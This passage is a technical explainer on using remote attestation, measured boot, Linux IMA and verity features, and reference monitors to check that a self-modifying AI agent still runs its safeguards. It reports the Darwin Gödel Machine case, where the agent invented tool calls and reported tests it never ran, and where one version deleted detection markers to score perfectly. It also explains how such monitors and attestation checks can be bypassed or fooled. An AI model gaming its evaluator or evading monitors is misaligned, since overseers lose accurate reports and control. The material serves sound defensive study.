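# Verifying that a self-modifying agent still runs its safeguards with remote attestation

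## What remote attestation proves, and what a self-modifying agent changes

Remote attestation lets a machine give a remote party signed evidence of the software it runs. It matters wherever people depend on computers they cannot inspect. *RFC 9334* gives the example of a bank's back-end system that refuses to transact with another system unless it has established that the other system is in a good state. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium that writes specifications for security hardware, says in its *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* that attestation determines that a device is authentic, has a known configuration and is running "known software without unauthorized modifications".

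An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or querying an online service, and carries them out through software tools. Each such action is a tool call. A self-modifying agent can also change the code, prompts, tools or settings that determine its own behaviour. Many of these changes are authorized, and may be what the customer is paying for. An outsider wants to know only whether certain safeguards are still in place after all the changes.

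Take one example agent, the same one throughout. A company runs it on a server and sells its services to clients, and the company makes three promises about it:

- **Rate limit.** The agent sends at most 100 requests an hour to outside services.
- **Protected files.** The agent never writes to a folder that holds the company's policies for it.
- **Honest audit record.** Every tool call appears in a log, as it happened.

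The clients cannot see the server, so even if the company published the agent's code, they could not tell whether the server was running that code. Attestation is meant to let them check.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, often 256 bits, called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing one character produces a very different hash. Nobody has a practical way to construct a second file that matches a given hash, so a hash can be used to identify a piece of software. In attestation, a measurement is the hash of a piece of code or configuration, recorded before it runs.

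A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can check that this private key produced the signature and that the message has not changed since.

An agent cannot prove that its safeguards ran just by signing its own log. As Sokolov (2026) explains in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, a signature identifies the key that signed a record, but not the state of the machine that wrote it. An operator could swap the model for a cheaper one or switch off a safety filter, and the log would still be well formed and correctly signed, even though it was wrong. Attestation avoids this problem by giving the signing key to a component that the software under examination cannot alter.

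### One exchange, from challenge to decision

RFC 9334, an informational document of the Internet Engineering Task Force that the RFC Editor announced in January 2023, supplies the names for the parties. The attester is the machine giving evidence, here the company's server. The verifier checks that evidence. The relying party acts on the outcome, and here it is a client deciding whether to hand the agent some work. One exchange runs like this:

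1. The client asks the verifier for a challenge. The verifier generates a nonce, a random number that nobody could have predicted, and the client passes it to the server.
2. A protected component of the server collects the measurements. On many machines this component includes a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip or piece of firmware that stores measurements and signs them.
3. The same component puts the measurements and the nonce into one document and signs it. This is the attestation report. The server returns it to the client, who forwards it unread to the verifier.
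4. The verifier checks the signature against the hardware manufacturer's certificate, checks that the nonce is the one it issued, and compares each measurement with a reference value, meaning the measurement it expects from approved software.
5. The verifier sends the client a signed result, and the client applies its own policy: go ahead, restrict the agent's access, or refuse.

Birkholz and colleagues liken this arrangement to an employer's background check. They also describe a passport version, in which the server obtains the verifier's result itself and shows it to each client. This saves work when there are many clients, but the result they see is older. In either version, somebody has to act on the result. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out that attestation does nothing for security if the verifier only logs results where nobody checks them.

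The measurements in step 2 come from a chain of hashes. Code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader hashes the operating system kernel, and the kernel can then hash an application. No earlier stage measures the first component, called the root of trust, so the verifier has to assume it is trustworthy. Some of the grounds for this assumption are not technical. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026), a draft for public review, lists design reviews, audits of the manufacturing process and physical security.

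The standard also lets one organisation play several roles. Sardar, Fossati and Frost, in *SoK*, a survey of attestation in cloud computing, criticise the standard as ambiguous about the difference between a role and the entity that fills it. The difference matters to the clients because, if the company that runs the agent also runs the verifier and picks the reference values, a passing result amounts to the company's own signed claim.

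### What the nonce does and does not date

A report's signature does not expire, so without the nonce the company could collect one report while the approved software was running and keep presenting it for as long as the keys and reference values stayed the same. Because the nonce is unpredictable, a report that contains it must have been created after the challenge.

Sokolov found this check missing from Project Veraison, an open-source reference implementation of a verifier. Its two schemes for appraising TPM reports never compared the nonce in the report with the one the verifier had issued, though three schemes for other kinds of hardware did. An old but genuine report therefore still passed, whatever had happened to the machine since. Sokolov established this for one scheme by experiment, using evidence from a software emulation of a TPM, and for the other by reading the source code.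 Sokolov told the maintainers on 28 June 2026 and showed that the replayed report failed once the check was added. A contributor's patch of 10 July, which a maintainer approved, makes the nonce available for comparison but doesn't include the rule that compares it.

Even a correct nonce check dates only the signature. Birkholz and colleagues write the freshness test as

$t_{\text{result}} - t_{\text{nonce}} < T$

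where $t_{\text{nonce}}$ is the moment the verifier sent the challenge, $t_{\text{result}}$ the moment it produced its result, and $T$ the longest delay it will accept. The measurements inside the report may be far older than the report. To bound their age as well, the verifier has to add the time that passed on the attester between taking the measurement ($t_{\text{value}}$) and generating the evidence ($t_{\text{evidence}}$):

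$(t_{\text{result}} - t_{\text{nonce}}) + (t_{\text{evidence}} - t_{\text{value}}) < T$

Suppose the company's server started on 1 March and hashed the agent's code at start-up. On 31 March a client sends a challenge and gets an answer two seconds later. The evidence is two seconds old under the simpler test, which counts from the challenge, but thirty days old under the fuller test, which counts from the hash. The verifier can run the fuller test only if it trusts the attester to report the time since the hash correctly. The machine's state can also change immediately after it produces the report. Birkholz and colleagues treat such a change as always possible, and aim only to keep the evidence as recent as the verifier requires and the verifier's result as recent as the relying party requires.

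Thirty days may be harmless for a bank's back-end server, because nobody expects its kernel to rewrite itself, but the example agent may have rewritten itself several times within a few hours.

### Loaded, still running, well behaved

Attestation directly supports only the claim that the approved code was loaded. Someone who hears "the server passed attestation" may also take it to mean that the same code is still running, or that it behaves well.

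*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies attestation to an enclave, a program or virtual machine that the processor isolates from the rest of its host. A successful check gives evidence that the system "was launched with the approved software state". The measurement being checked is a hash of the initial code and configuration.

To conclude that the code that was loaded is still running, a verifier must assume that nothing has changed it since. On ordinary servers, read-only storage and restrictions on who can install software more or less justify that assumption. A self-modifying agent violates it by design. If the server measures the agent's code at start-up and the agent then edits it, the report still matches the reference value even though the code has changed. Measuring again after each edit fixes this, but the new hash matches no reference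 value. Because any edit scrambles the whole hash, the verifier can't tell from it whether the agent fixed a typo or deleted a rate limit.

Much of what shapes an agent also falls outside what a start-up measurement normally covers. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives), the file that describes the agent's persona and goals, its tools and its credentials, and notes that all of these can be changed. It criticizes current methods of authenticating agents for checking the container but not its content. For example, the hash of a language interpreter stays the same whichever script the interpreter runs.

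Researchers noticed the general problem long before language-model agents existed. In *Semantic Remote Attestation* (2004), Haldar, Chandra and Franz called existing attestation techniques static and inexpressive. Kil and colleagues later argued that practical attestation must address properties of the running system as well as its state at boot, as *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) recounts.

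Attestation does not show that a program behaves well, because a program can be authentic, unmodified and bad. Bechtold (2005), in *Semantic Remote Attestation*, a commentary on the proposal by Haldar and colleagues, argued that attestation should establish whether a program behaves maliciously, not just which program it is. The objection is fair, but a hash only identifies the code. Someone still has to judge the code by reading it, testing it or proving something about it. The Trusted Computing Group likewise says of its own technology that a software hash becomes meaningful once it is tied to something like an audit. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) observes that if the company declines to disclose its code, attestation alone cannot convince a verifier that the code has any particular trust property. An independent auditor could, however, inspect the code privately and publish a verdict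 attached to its hash.

### Safeguards inside the agent and outside it

How much of this difficulty carries over to the three promises depends on where the company has put the safeguards.

The safeguards may be part of the agent, such as a counter in its main loop, an instruction in its prompt to leave the policy folder alone, or a line of code that logs each tool call. The agent can then edit them, so outsiders would need to know its current code, which is difficult for the reasons just described. This arrangement is common. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, took 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks and looked for their counterparts in deployed agents. They judged 11 to have carried over with their protection intact and 65 to be missing, including resource quotas and tamper-proof audit, which closely resemble the rate limit and the honest record. The agents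 they examined write their own audit logs. In experiments on three widely used coding agents, they also found permission checks attached to individual tools instead of the whole process, so a write that one tool refused could still go through another. They attribute these gaps to agent developers treating the model as a cooperative component, whereas operating systems assume that a running program may be hostile.

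The alternative is a reference monitor, a small component that the agent cannot write to and that all its actions must pass through. The idea goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). Li and colleagues give the three criteria that security engineers still use, and rules in a prompt meet none of them. Nothing may bypass the monitor, nothing may tamper with it, and it must be possible to verify that it is correct.

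A reference monitor stops a denied request before it takes effect, whereas a system that watches and reacts may be too late. *AgentBouncer* (2026) applies such a monitor to an agent's requests to the operating system. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a gateway between agents and their tools, which is close to what the example agent would need. The gateway logs every call with the decision on it and applies rate limits for each agent, tool and session.

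To enforce a rate limit, the monitor must keep state between tool calls. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) formalises this with a state $s_k$ that the monitor holds before the agent's $k$-th tool call $t_k$. The monitor computes the state that would follow, $s' = \Delta(s_k, t_k)$, and applies its policy to $s'$. If the policy permits the call, the call runs and $s'$ becomes the new state; otherwise the monitor blocks the call and keeps $s_k$. For the example agent, the state can be the number of requests sent so far this hour. With a limit of 100, the monitor permits the request that raises the count from 99 to 100, then blocks the next one and leaves the count at 100.

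Measuring the monitor's code cannot establish its current count or whether somebody has reset it. The code has the same hash at a count of 3 as at a count of 100, and setting the count back to zero does not change the hash.

Moving the safeguards out of the agent and into a separate monitor makes verification much easier. The agent can rewrite itself daily while the monitor stays fixed, so the verifier can keep using the same reference value, and an auditor can read a small program instead of a large, changing one. Clients then need evidence that the approved monitor was loaded, that it is still in place, and that the agent can reach the outside world only through it.

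Those routes are hard to count. According to *Kairos* (2026), a monitor placed where the agent calls its tools detects only the actions the agent declares, so *Kairos* puts its own monitor at the boundary where data enters and leaves the isolated system. *Governed MCP* (2026), a design that builds such checks into an operating system, withdraws its earlier claim that all 123 paths from agent to system were mediated. A rebuilt test found 59 paths, of which 43 were mediated. A genuine matching hash for that monitor would not have revealed that the original claim was false.

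Attestation also does not restrain the agent. The Trusted Computing Group's draft framework places it in a separate layer from access control and enforcement. The monitor stops the 101st request by refusing it, while the attestation report gives people elsewhere evidence that a monitor with that rule was started.

### Who might defeat the check

Whether the evidence holds up depends on who is trying to undermine it, and for the example agent there are three candidates.

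The agent can change whatever its permissions allow. An edit that removes the request counter has the same effect whether it is meant as sabotage or as a way to finish a task sooner. The agent has no physical access to the server and, if the server is properly configured, no control over the operating system. If the agent is the only threat, a sound reference monitor may be all the company needs to assure itself that the safeguards still run.

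The clients also have to consider the company as operator. It can install a different monitor, start the server with other software, withhold records or present old evidence, and it may have commercial reasons to do so. Attestation is useful here because a monitor can't protect clients from the party that installed it. Birkholz and colleagues accordingly note that in many cases a device's owner must not be able to extract its attestation keys or modify the component that uses them.

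People with physical access to the server are also a threat. Birkholz and colleagues warn that possession of a device makes a number of attacks possible, and note that a verifier may reasonably trust a machine on its own premises but distrust the same model of machine elsewhere. Clients checking a company's agent are always dealing with a machine on someone else's premises. If someone with physical access obtains the attestation key, they can sign a report containing any measurements and a fresh nonce, and it will pass verification. Sometimes this person is the operator, but when the company rents its server from a cloud provider, it is more likely to be a member of the provider's staff.

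Each case below specifies the assumed adversary, because a design that is secure against the agent can fail completely against the company that runs the agent.

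## The Darwin Gödel Machine: an agent that removed its own detection markers

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a coding agent that rewrites its own program, tests each new version and keeps the versions in an archive. Researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI released it in 2025. One version of the agent disabled a check on its own honesty, and the researchers, who did not use remote attestation, published how they found out.

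The name comes from the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that doing so will improve its expected results. Such proofs are infeasible for most changes to an AI system. For example, a new tool for running tests may help or confuse an agent, depending on the model and the task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced proof with trial and error in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

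### How the agent rewrites itself

The first version is a small Python program around Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. It has one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and editing files. Each round then has four steps:

1. An outer program picks a parent from the archive. It favours versions with high scores and few children, but every version has some chance.
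2. The parent analyses the logs of its own attempts at benchmark tasks and proposes a feature to add.
3. The parent writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new version.
4. The outer program scores the new version on a benchmark and adds it to the archive if it still runs and can still edit code.

The agent could edit anything in its own Python code, including its prompts, tools and workflow, but not the language model or the outer program that kept the archive and chose the parents. Many of the changes were practical. One let the agent replace a single string in a file instead of overwriting the whole file. Another made it attempt a task several times and use a model to pick the best attempt.

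*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes agents that update the model itself from agents that update the scaffold around it (the prompts, memory, tools and control logic). The Darwin Gödel Machine changes only its scaffold.

### Self-improving agents in 2025 and in late 2026

Over 80 rounds, the agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The SWE-bench result is for a staged subset, as Darzi, Balija and He (2026) note in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*. Only versions that did well on a few tasks were tested on more, up to 200. In a control run where the original agent made all the changes, progress soon tapered off, which suggests that the later versions had become better at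 editing agents as well as at solving the tasks.

Later work has far exceeded these scores. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) raised an open model's Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the code around it, and the same code reached 96.9% with a different model. Better models explain part of the gap, since the open model started well above the Darwin Gödel Machine's final score.

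Newer systems have also changed the improvement process. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed, hand-written procedure produced the instruction for each change. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure editable too in *Hyperagents*. AIDE², described in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), ran on its own for eight days. It proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent and accepted seven based on hidden test scores. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) presents ELITE, an agent that decides which changes to keep without using the new versions' benchmark results.

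Even so, parts of these systems stay fixed. In the main experiments of *Hyperagents*, the fixed parts were the models, the evaluation and the selection of parents. In AIDE², the fixed part was the rule that the best-scoring agent wins. Fixed parts are the easiest to attest, so it matters to clients which parts are fixed and what they control.

Nobody has shown that such systems accelerate without limit. Srikanth and colleagues tested whether an improved agent was better at producing further improvements than the human-designed agent, but three runs of each showed no clear difference. In the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) likewise finds that systems keep useful changes and sometimes get better at producing them, but that reliable acceleration remains unproven.

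Self-improving agents are nevertheless moving from research prototypes to deployed systems, according to Ren and colleagues. AI companies also use their models to build the next ones, though with staff involved. Anthropic said in May 2026 that Claude had written 80% of its merged code (Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The evaluation organisation METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that Anthropic had achieved in one year what would have taken two at its earlier pace, and that AI help with coding accounted for 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

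### Invented tests and missing markers

When the Darwin Gödel Machine's record of its earlier steps grew very long, Claude sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one published example, it reported that six tests had passed when it had run none of them. The false log became part of the agent's input. According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the agent later treated its code changes as having passed their tests. An audit record built from this text would have been wrong even though no one intended to deceive.

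The researchers next asked the system to fix the fault. They ran each new version on three SWE-bench tasks and awarded up to 2 points. A version earned the first point if its logs contained no invented tool calls, and could then earn the second by using tools in every call to the model. To detect invented tool calls, the researchers had the agent's program write special markers whenever a tool actually ran. If the markers also appeared in text the model wrote, the model was imitating a tool call. The researchers instructed the agent to leave the markers alone.

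Over 150 rounds, one version reached 1.67 by reducing the problem. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after two modifications because it had removed the markers, so the detector reported success even though the agent had not solved the problem. Zhang and colleagues call this objective hacking, meaning that an agent optimizes a measurable score instead of doing what the score was supposed to measure.

The researchers had hidden the detector from the agent because they found that objective hacking was more frequent when the agent could see the detector. But the detector relied on markers written by the agent's own code, so hiding it did not protect its evidence. The example agent's audit promise would have the same weakness if a line in the agent's main loop wrote the log, even if an independent program checked the log afterwards. A gateway that carries out the tool calls and logs them itself does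 not have this problem, because an invented test run would send no command through the gateway and so would leave no entry in its log.

### What the archive recorded

Sakana AI credits the archive with exposing the trick. The archive links each version to its parent, so the researchers could see which lines had changed. The agent could not alter this history, because the outer program maintained it. The run logs were much less reliable because the agent's code wrote them. They contained invented tests and later lost their markers, but the edit history preserved the change that removed the markers.

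The archive did not prevent the cheating, however. The scoring function ranked the cheating version first, and a person had to read the code to discover why. Sakana AI says that this attempt was easy to detect but that preventing such attempts needs more work. Reading the code may also become harder. Srikanth and colleagues find the agents that AIDE² produced hard to interpret, and cannot tell which components drive performance and which, if any, are unused.

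The researchers were also reading their own archive on machines they controlled. The example agent's clients would get the history from the company, so they would need evidence that it had not dropped or replaced entries. Append-only logs address this problem.

Keeping every version also does not ensure that a safe one runs. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reused the Darwin Gödel Machine's functions for maintaining its archive and choosing parents, but for agents that had to respect changing permissions. Partway through, they introduced a new way for a permission to lapse, which made some previously correct programs unsafe. In 22 of 48 histories, selection by the old scores kept an unsafe program in place, although each of those archives contained a correct alternative. Retesting the stored programs and updating their scores fixed all 22 on the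 original set of tests, but 3 of the 48 selected programs were still unsafe on separately composed tests.

### What a hash of the code would have shown

If a verifier had measured the Darwin Gödel Machine's code before each version ran, the version that reduced invented tool use and the version that hid it would both have failed a comparison with the original reference value. The hashes would not have shown which version was which. If the verifier had instead approved the highest-scoring version, it would have approved the one that hid its invented tool use.

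The verifier could not treat every change near a safeguard as hostile. For example, AIDE² patched a faulty scoring script that had crashed on all of a task's test cases whenever one failed, fixing the evaluation without exploiting it. On separate tasks, the share of cases in which the AIDE² agents gamed a measured speed score fell from 55% to 32% over the run, although nobody had selected for this.

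A safeguard can also stop working while the agent's hash stays the same. In the permissions experiment, some agents had learned to save time by storing the answer to a permission check. This worked until the service allowed permissions to depend on a grant made elsewhere. Someone could then withdraw the original grant without changing the stored answer, and the agent kept acting. The agent's code had not changed, so a verifier using the reference value from the earlier approval would still have accepted it.

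Measuring the fixed outer program and detector would not have exposed the missing markers either. The agent had not changed them, so both could have matched their reference values throughout.

A hash could still have tied a running agent to its entry in the archive, and so to an auditor's verdict on that entry. But an auditor would have to review every deployed version, which is one reason researchers have proposed other ways to attest code that is meant to change.

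### A gate outside the agent's tools

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that cannot rewrite its program. It can propose written rules for its future behaviour, such as "verify the target path before any destructive action", but an external gate decides which rules persist. The agent's tools do not let it edit the evaluator, the gate, the stored test cases or the promotion record, which states the evidence for each accepted rule.

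When the evaluator detects a failure, the agent inspects what went wrong and writes a rule. The gate then replays up to three earlier failures and up to two protected cases, which are sessions containing behaviour that had previously scored well. For a replayed session $s_i$ and a metric $j$ between 0 and 1, let $\Delta_j(s_i)$ be the new score minus the old one, and let $\hat{\jmath}$ be the metric that the rule is meant to improve. The gate accepts the rule if

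$\Delta_{\hat{\jmath}}(s_i) \geq 0.05$ for at least one failure, and $\Delta_j(s_i) > -0.05$ for every replayed session and every metric.

A rule that raises its target score by 0.30 therefore passes if no other score gets noticeably worse, but fails if any of them drops by 0.06. The rule is already active while the gate tests it, so a harmful rule can affect the agent's behaviour before the gate rejects it.

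The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate accepted 1,244. Replay led to 383 of the rejections. In 211 of those, the rule fixed the failure that prompted it but damaged something that used to work. This is good evidence that an agent's own judgement of its repairs is not enough. The true rate of such damage may be higher, because the gate checked at most two protected cases each time.

The evidence that the harness improves performance is weaker. Tayebati and colleagues compared agents with and without it in 16 matched pairs across three benchmarks. The task-completion score was higher with the harness in all 16, but only two of the confidence intervals excluded zero. They did not test a version that accepted rules immediately, so they cannot say how much of the gain came from the gate. In one configuration, the harness's advantage of 0.017 became a deficit of 0.016 as the number of active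 rules grew from 13 to 70, although each rule had been through the gate. The harness also raised costs by 72% and made runs about 1.7 to 7 times slower.

The researchers explicitly assume that the agent is not adversarial, and the harness's security depends on this. They do not defend against an agent that manipulates the evaluator, bypasses the workspace where it writes rules, or makes its changes persist through some other channel. Removing detection markers to get a perfect score manipulates the evaluator, so the harness's stated protections do not cover the behaviour seen in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The harness also does not protect against a dishonest operator, who could replace the gate or edit the promotion record.

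Attestation could help a client check that the operator is running the gate, because the gate's code stays the same while the rules change. The client would still need to know how well the gate works on the relevant tasks. On one of the three benchmarks, replay was impossible, so the gate only checked whether the failure recurred in the next three sessions and did not test for damage elsewhere. It rejected no rules in the four runs on that benchmark, and a hash of its code would not have shown that it was using this check instead of replay.

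## Measured boot on a Linux server, and whether protected files are unchanged

The company's promise about the policy folder suits attestation better than its promises about request limits and logs, because the folder's contents are supposed to stay the same. An auditor can hash the files once, and clients can compare later hashes with those values. But the server's operating system computes the later hashes, and a compromised operating system could report the hashes clients expect. Clients therefore first need evidence about the operating system, which on a Linux server comes from measured boot, a process that records the chain of start-up hashes in the TPM.

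### From firmware to kernel

The chain starts with the firmware, which on most servers follows a standard called UEFI. Each stage sends the hash of the next to the TPM before starting it. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, used this sequence on a machine running Fedora Linux:

| Stage in control | What it hashes | TPM register |
|---|---|---|
| UEFI firmware | The shim, a small loader that Microsoft has signed | 4 |
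| UEFI firmware | The Secure Boot settings | 7 |
| Shim | GRUB, the Linux bootloader | 4 |
| GRUB | The options it passes to the kernel | 8 |
| GRUB | The initial file system and the kernel | 9 |
| Script in the initial file system | The program that starts all other services, and the policies of two kernel security modules | 11 |

Thomas and colleagues added the last row themselves, and it matters later because those two policies protect files.

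Many machines also use Secure Boot, which checks each component's signature and normally halts if a check fails. Measured boot does not stop the boot process, so a malicious bootloader can still run. But its hash is recorded in the TPM before it starts, and it cannot remove that record, as Lacko and Švenda (2026) explain in *TPMSpy*.

### The register update rule

A TPM has 24 of these registers, called Platform Configuration Registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into one. It can only submit a measurement $m$, and the TPM then computes

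$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \,\|\, m)$

where $H$ is a cryptographic hash function and $\|$ joins two strings end to end. The registers that record the boot are meant to return to their starting value only when the machine loses power.

Suppose three components with measurements $a$, $b$ and $c$ go into one register that starts at $R_0$:

$R_1 = H(R_0 \,\|\, a), \quad R_2 = H(R_1 \,\|\, b), \quad R_3 = H(R_2 \,\|\, c)$

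If someone modifies the second component, its measurement becomes $b'$. The register then holds $R_2' = H(R_1 \,\|\, b')$ after the second step and $R_3' = H(R_2' \,\|\, c)$ after the third. The final value differs from $R_3$ even though the third component is unchanged.

A toy rule with small numbers makes this easier to follow. Multiply the old value by 7, add the measurement and keep the last two digits:

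| Component | Original measurement | Register | Measurement after the change | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | | 0 |
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 30 | 14 | 31 | 15 |
| Third | 45 | 43 | 45 | 50 |

The toy rule would be useless for security because anyone could replace the third component with one that measures 38 and bring the register back to 43. With a real hash function, nobody has a practical way to find a measurement that compensates for an earlier change.

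### Replaying the event log

The verifier can't tell from the final value which components ran, so the server also keeps an event log that lists each measurement and the register it went into. Lacko and Švenda explain that the verifier checks the signature and the individual hashes, then replays the log by applying the update rule to each entry in turn and checks that the results equal the signed values.

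The log can be stored in ordinary memory because tampering with it makes the replay end at a different value from the one the TPM signed. If someone edited the toy log to show 30 for the second component, the replay would end at 43, but the TPM would have signed 50.

Replaying the log cannot reveal a component that nobody measured, because the component is missing from both the log and the registers, and the two still agree. The verifier has to know in advance which measurements a complete boot produces, and this is difficult. Lacko and Švenda placed a recorder between virtual machines and an emulated TPM, and captured every command during 1,000 boots for each of many versions of systemd from 2020 to 2025. Systemd is the software that starts services on most Linux systems. The recorded commands matched the logs, but the kernel's file measurements and those of some systemd services were in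 separate files. A verifier that requested only the main boot log therefore could not account for the values in registers 10, 11 and 15.

The pattern also changed between versions. One release moved the measurement of the kernel's options from register 8 to register 12, and older releases made a measurement that their documentation did not mention. On one Fedora system, Lacko and Švenda did not find two measurements that the documentation had led them to expect. A reference value therefore applies to a particular version and configuration. Someone independent of the company has to keep the list of reference values up to date, or the example agent's clients will see failures after honest updates and may learn to ignore them.

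### Recording files as Linux uses them

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a part of the kernel, continues measuring after boot. When a program opens or runs a file that matches IMA's policy, IMA hashes the contents, adds an entry to its own log and extends register 10. According to the IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts*, the first entry is a hash of registers 0 to 9, which ties the list of files to the boot that preceded it. A verifier replays this log the same way as the boot log. Keylime, an open-source attestation service, checks both logs, though its *Attestation Security* cautions that the security of any such service depends heavily on how people deploy it.

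IMA can also refuse access to a file, a feature its documentation calls appraisal. The company could sign each policy file with a private key that it keeps on another machine. One rule would make the kernel refuse to open a policy file whose signature no longer matched, and another would stop programs from opening a signed file for writing. Plain hashes would not be enough, because IMA would update the stored hash after every permitted write, and an edit by the agent would then pass the next check.

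Appraisal protects the folder from the agent, but not from the company, which holds the signing key and could sign a weaker policy. The kernel would accept the new file, but the measurement log would then contain a hash the auditor had never approved, and clients would see it the next time they checked.

They would see it only if the measurement rules covered the file. The IMA documentation's *IMA Policy* describes the main built-in policy, which measures every program the kernel runs, along with shared libraries, kernel modules and firmware. This policy measures data files only when root, the administrator account, opens them for reading, and it skips several special file systems, including tmpfs, which holds files in memory. If the agent's gateway reads its own policy files under an ordinary account, IMA won't measure them under the built-in rules, and the company has to add a rule for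 that folder. Clients therefore need to know which IMA policy is in force, which is why Thomas and colleagues measure the policy itself at boot.

Even with the right rule, the log records the contents that programs have read, which may differ from what the folder now holds. A changed file produces no entry until something reads it, and deleting a file produces none. By default, IMA also doesn't record a hash it has already seen, though a kernel build option changes this. If the company moved from version 1 of a policy to version 2 and then back to version 1, the log would list each version once and would not show which was current. Appraisal can also miss a change, because the signature covers a file's contents but not its name, so an attacker could replace one correctly signed file with another. The measurement log does include names, so a verifier can detect the substitution there.

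IMA is poorly suited to files that are meant to change. The IMA documentation advises against measuring logs and databases, because nobody can approve their hashes in advance and each change adds an entry to the measurement list. A typical system has perhaps 5,000 entries at boot and up to 100,000 later, at about 300 bytes each, but rules that cover frequently changing files can produce millions. The agent's audit record is such a file, so checking that it is accurate requires some other kind of evidence.

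### Checking contents against a known hash

IMA normally hashes a whole file when a program opens it. Two other Linux features, dm-verity and fs-verity, check data each time the kernel reads it from disk. Both use a Merkle tree. To build one, the kernel's tools split the data into blocks, usually of 4,096 bytes, and hash each block. They pack the hashes into new blocks, hash those, and repeat until one hash remains. This root hash represents all the data. A 256-bit hash takes 32 bytes, so each block holds 128 hashes. A disk of 32,768 blocks therefore needs 256 blocks of hashes at the first level, two at the second and one at the top. To check a block, the kernel hashes that block and at most three blocks of hashes above it, instead of the whole disk.

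With dm-verity, the hash tree covers an entire disk partition, which becomes read-only. If a block does not match the tree, the read fails. The Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* warns that the root hash must come from a trusted source, because there is no higher hash to check it against. The company can use measured boot for this by including the root hash in the options that the bootloader passes to the kernel. The bootloader records those options in a TPM register. A signed value for that register then identifies every byte of the partition, as long as the kernel enforces the check.

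The agent could not write to a policy folder on a dm-verity partition, and tampering with the disk from outside would cause read errors. Updates would be inconvenient, since changing even one sentence of a policy means building a new partition image and giving every verifier the new root hash. Clients would also need to check the dm-verity settings, because one option logs corrupted blocks but still lets the read go ahead, and another checks each data block only the first time it is read, which misses later tampering while the machine is running.

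The other feature, fs-verity, works on single files in an ordinary writable file system. Once the company enables it for a policy file, nobody can change that file's contents, whatever the file's permissions allow. The kernel checks the data when it is read and can report the file's hash immediately, however large the file is. But the *fs-verity* page of the Linux kernel documentation notes that people can still rename or delete the file, and that a copy loses the protection. fs-verity therefore doesn't guarantee that a policy file stays in its folder. To protect the folder as well, the company needs a rule about who may change it, or a gateway that checks each file's hash before obeying the policy. IMA can help because it can log fs-verity hashes.

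### New scripts and changes in memory

A self-modifying agent also writes new code. Suppose the example agent writes a script that cleans up its working files. It cannot save the script on the dm-verity partition, and dm-verity provides no evidence about files stored elsewhere. The agent could apply fs-verity to the script, which would freeze its contents and give it a reliable hash, but no auditor would have approved that hash.

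Whether IMA records the script depends on how the agent runs it. If the kernel starts the script directly, the built-in policy measures it like any other program. *Attestable Audit* (2026) relies on this to tie an auditor's verdict to a company's secret script. The IMA log, register 10 and a signed TPM report together show the hash of the script that ran. But an agent often starts an interpreter such as Python and gives it the script's name. The kernel then runs only the interpreter, which opens the script as data. The built-in policy records that script if root opens it, but not necessarily if an ordinary account does.

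Linux developers have been closing this gap. Linux 6.14 introduced a check that lets an interpreter find out whether the kernel would allow it to run a given file. Linus Torvalds merged it on 23 January 2025, according to the kernel's history log for check_exec.rst. However, the interpreter has to request the check, and *Executability check*, in the Linux kernel documentation, says that interpreters should ignore the result by default. Administrators can turn on settings that instruct interpreters to enforce the result and to refuse commands that do not come from a file. In a patch series for IPE, another Linux integrity module, Huang (2025) wrote that IPE could enforce rules on the interpreter but "has no visibility into the scripts that the interpreter executes". The patch connects IPE to the new check, but Huang notes that interpreters still need to adopt it.

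Recording every script would not help much, because a new script has no reference value to check it against. It is more practical to confine the agent's scripts so that they cannot write to the policy folder, and to attest that the confinement is in place.

IMA does not detect changes made only in memory. It hashes a file when a program first uses it, and its documentation treats later changes to the program's memory as out of scope. If an agent revises its instructions in memory without saving them, IMA has nothing to hash. IMA also misses changes that an attacker makes to a gateway's code in memory after the gateway starts. *Code Attestation for Monitor Compromise Detection* (Mifsud, 2025), a bachelor's dissertation, tests a way to detect such changes in monitors written in Java. The monitor answers a remote verifier's challenges with proofs computed from the code it has loaded. In tests,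 the prototype reliably detected changes to that code and added a moderate amount of processing time.

### Attesting the rule that protects the folder

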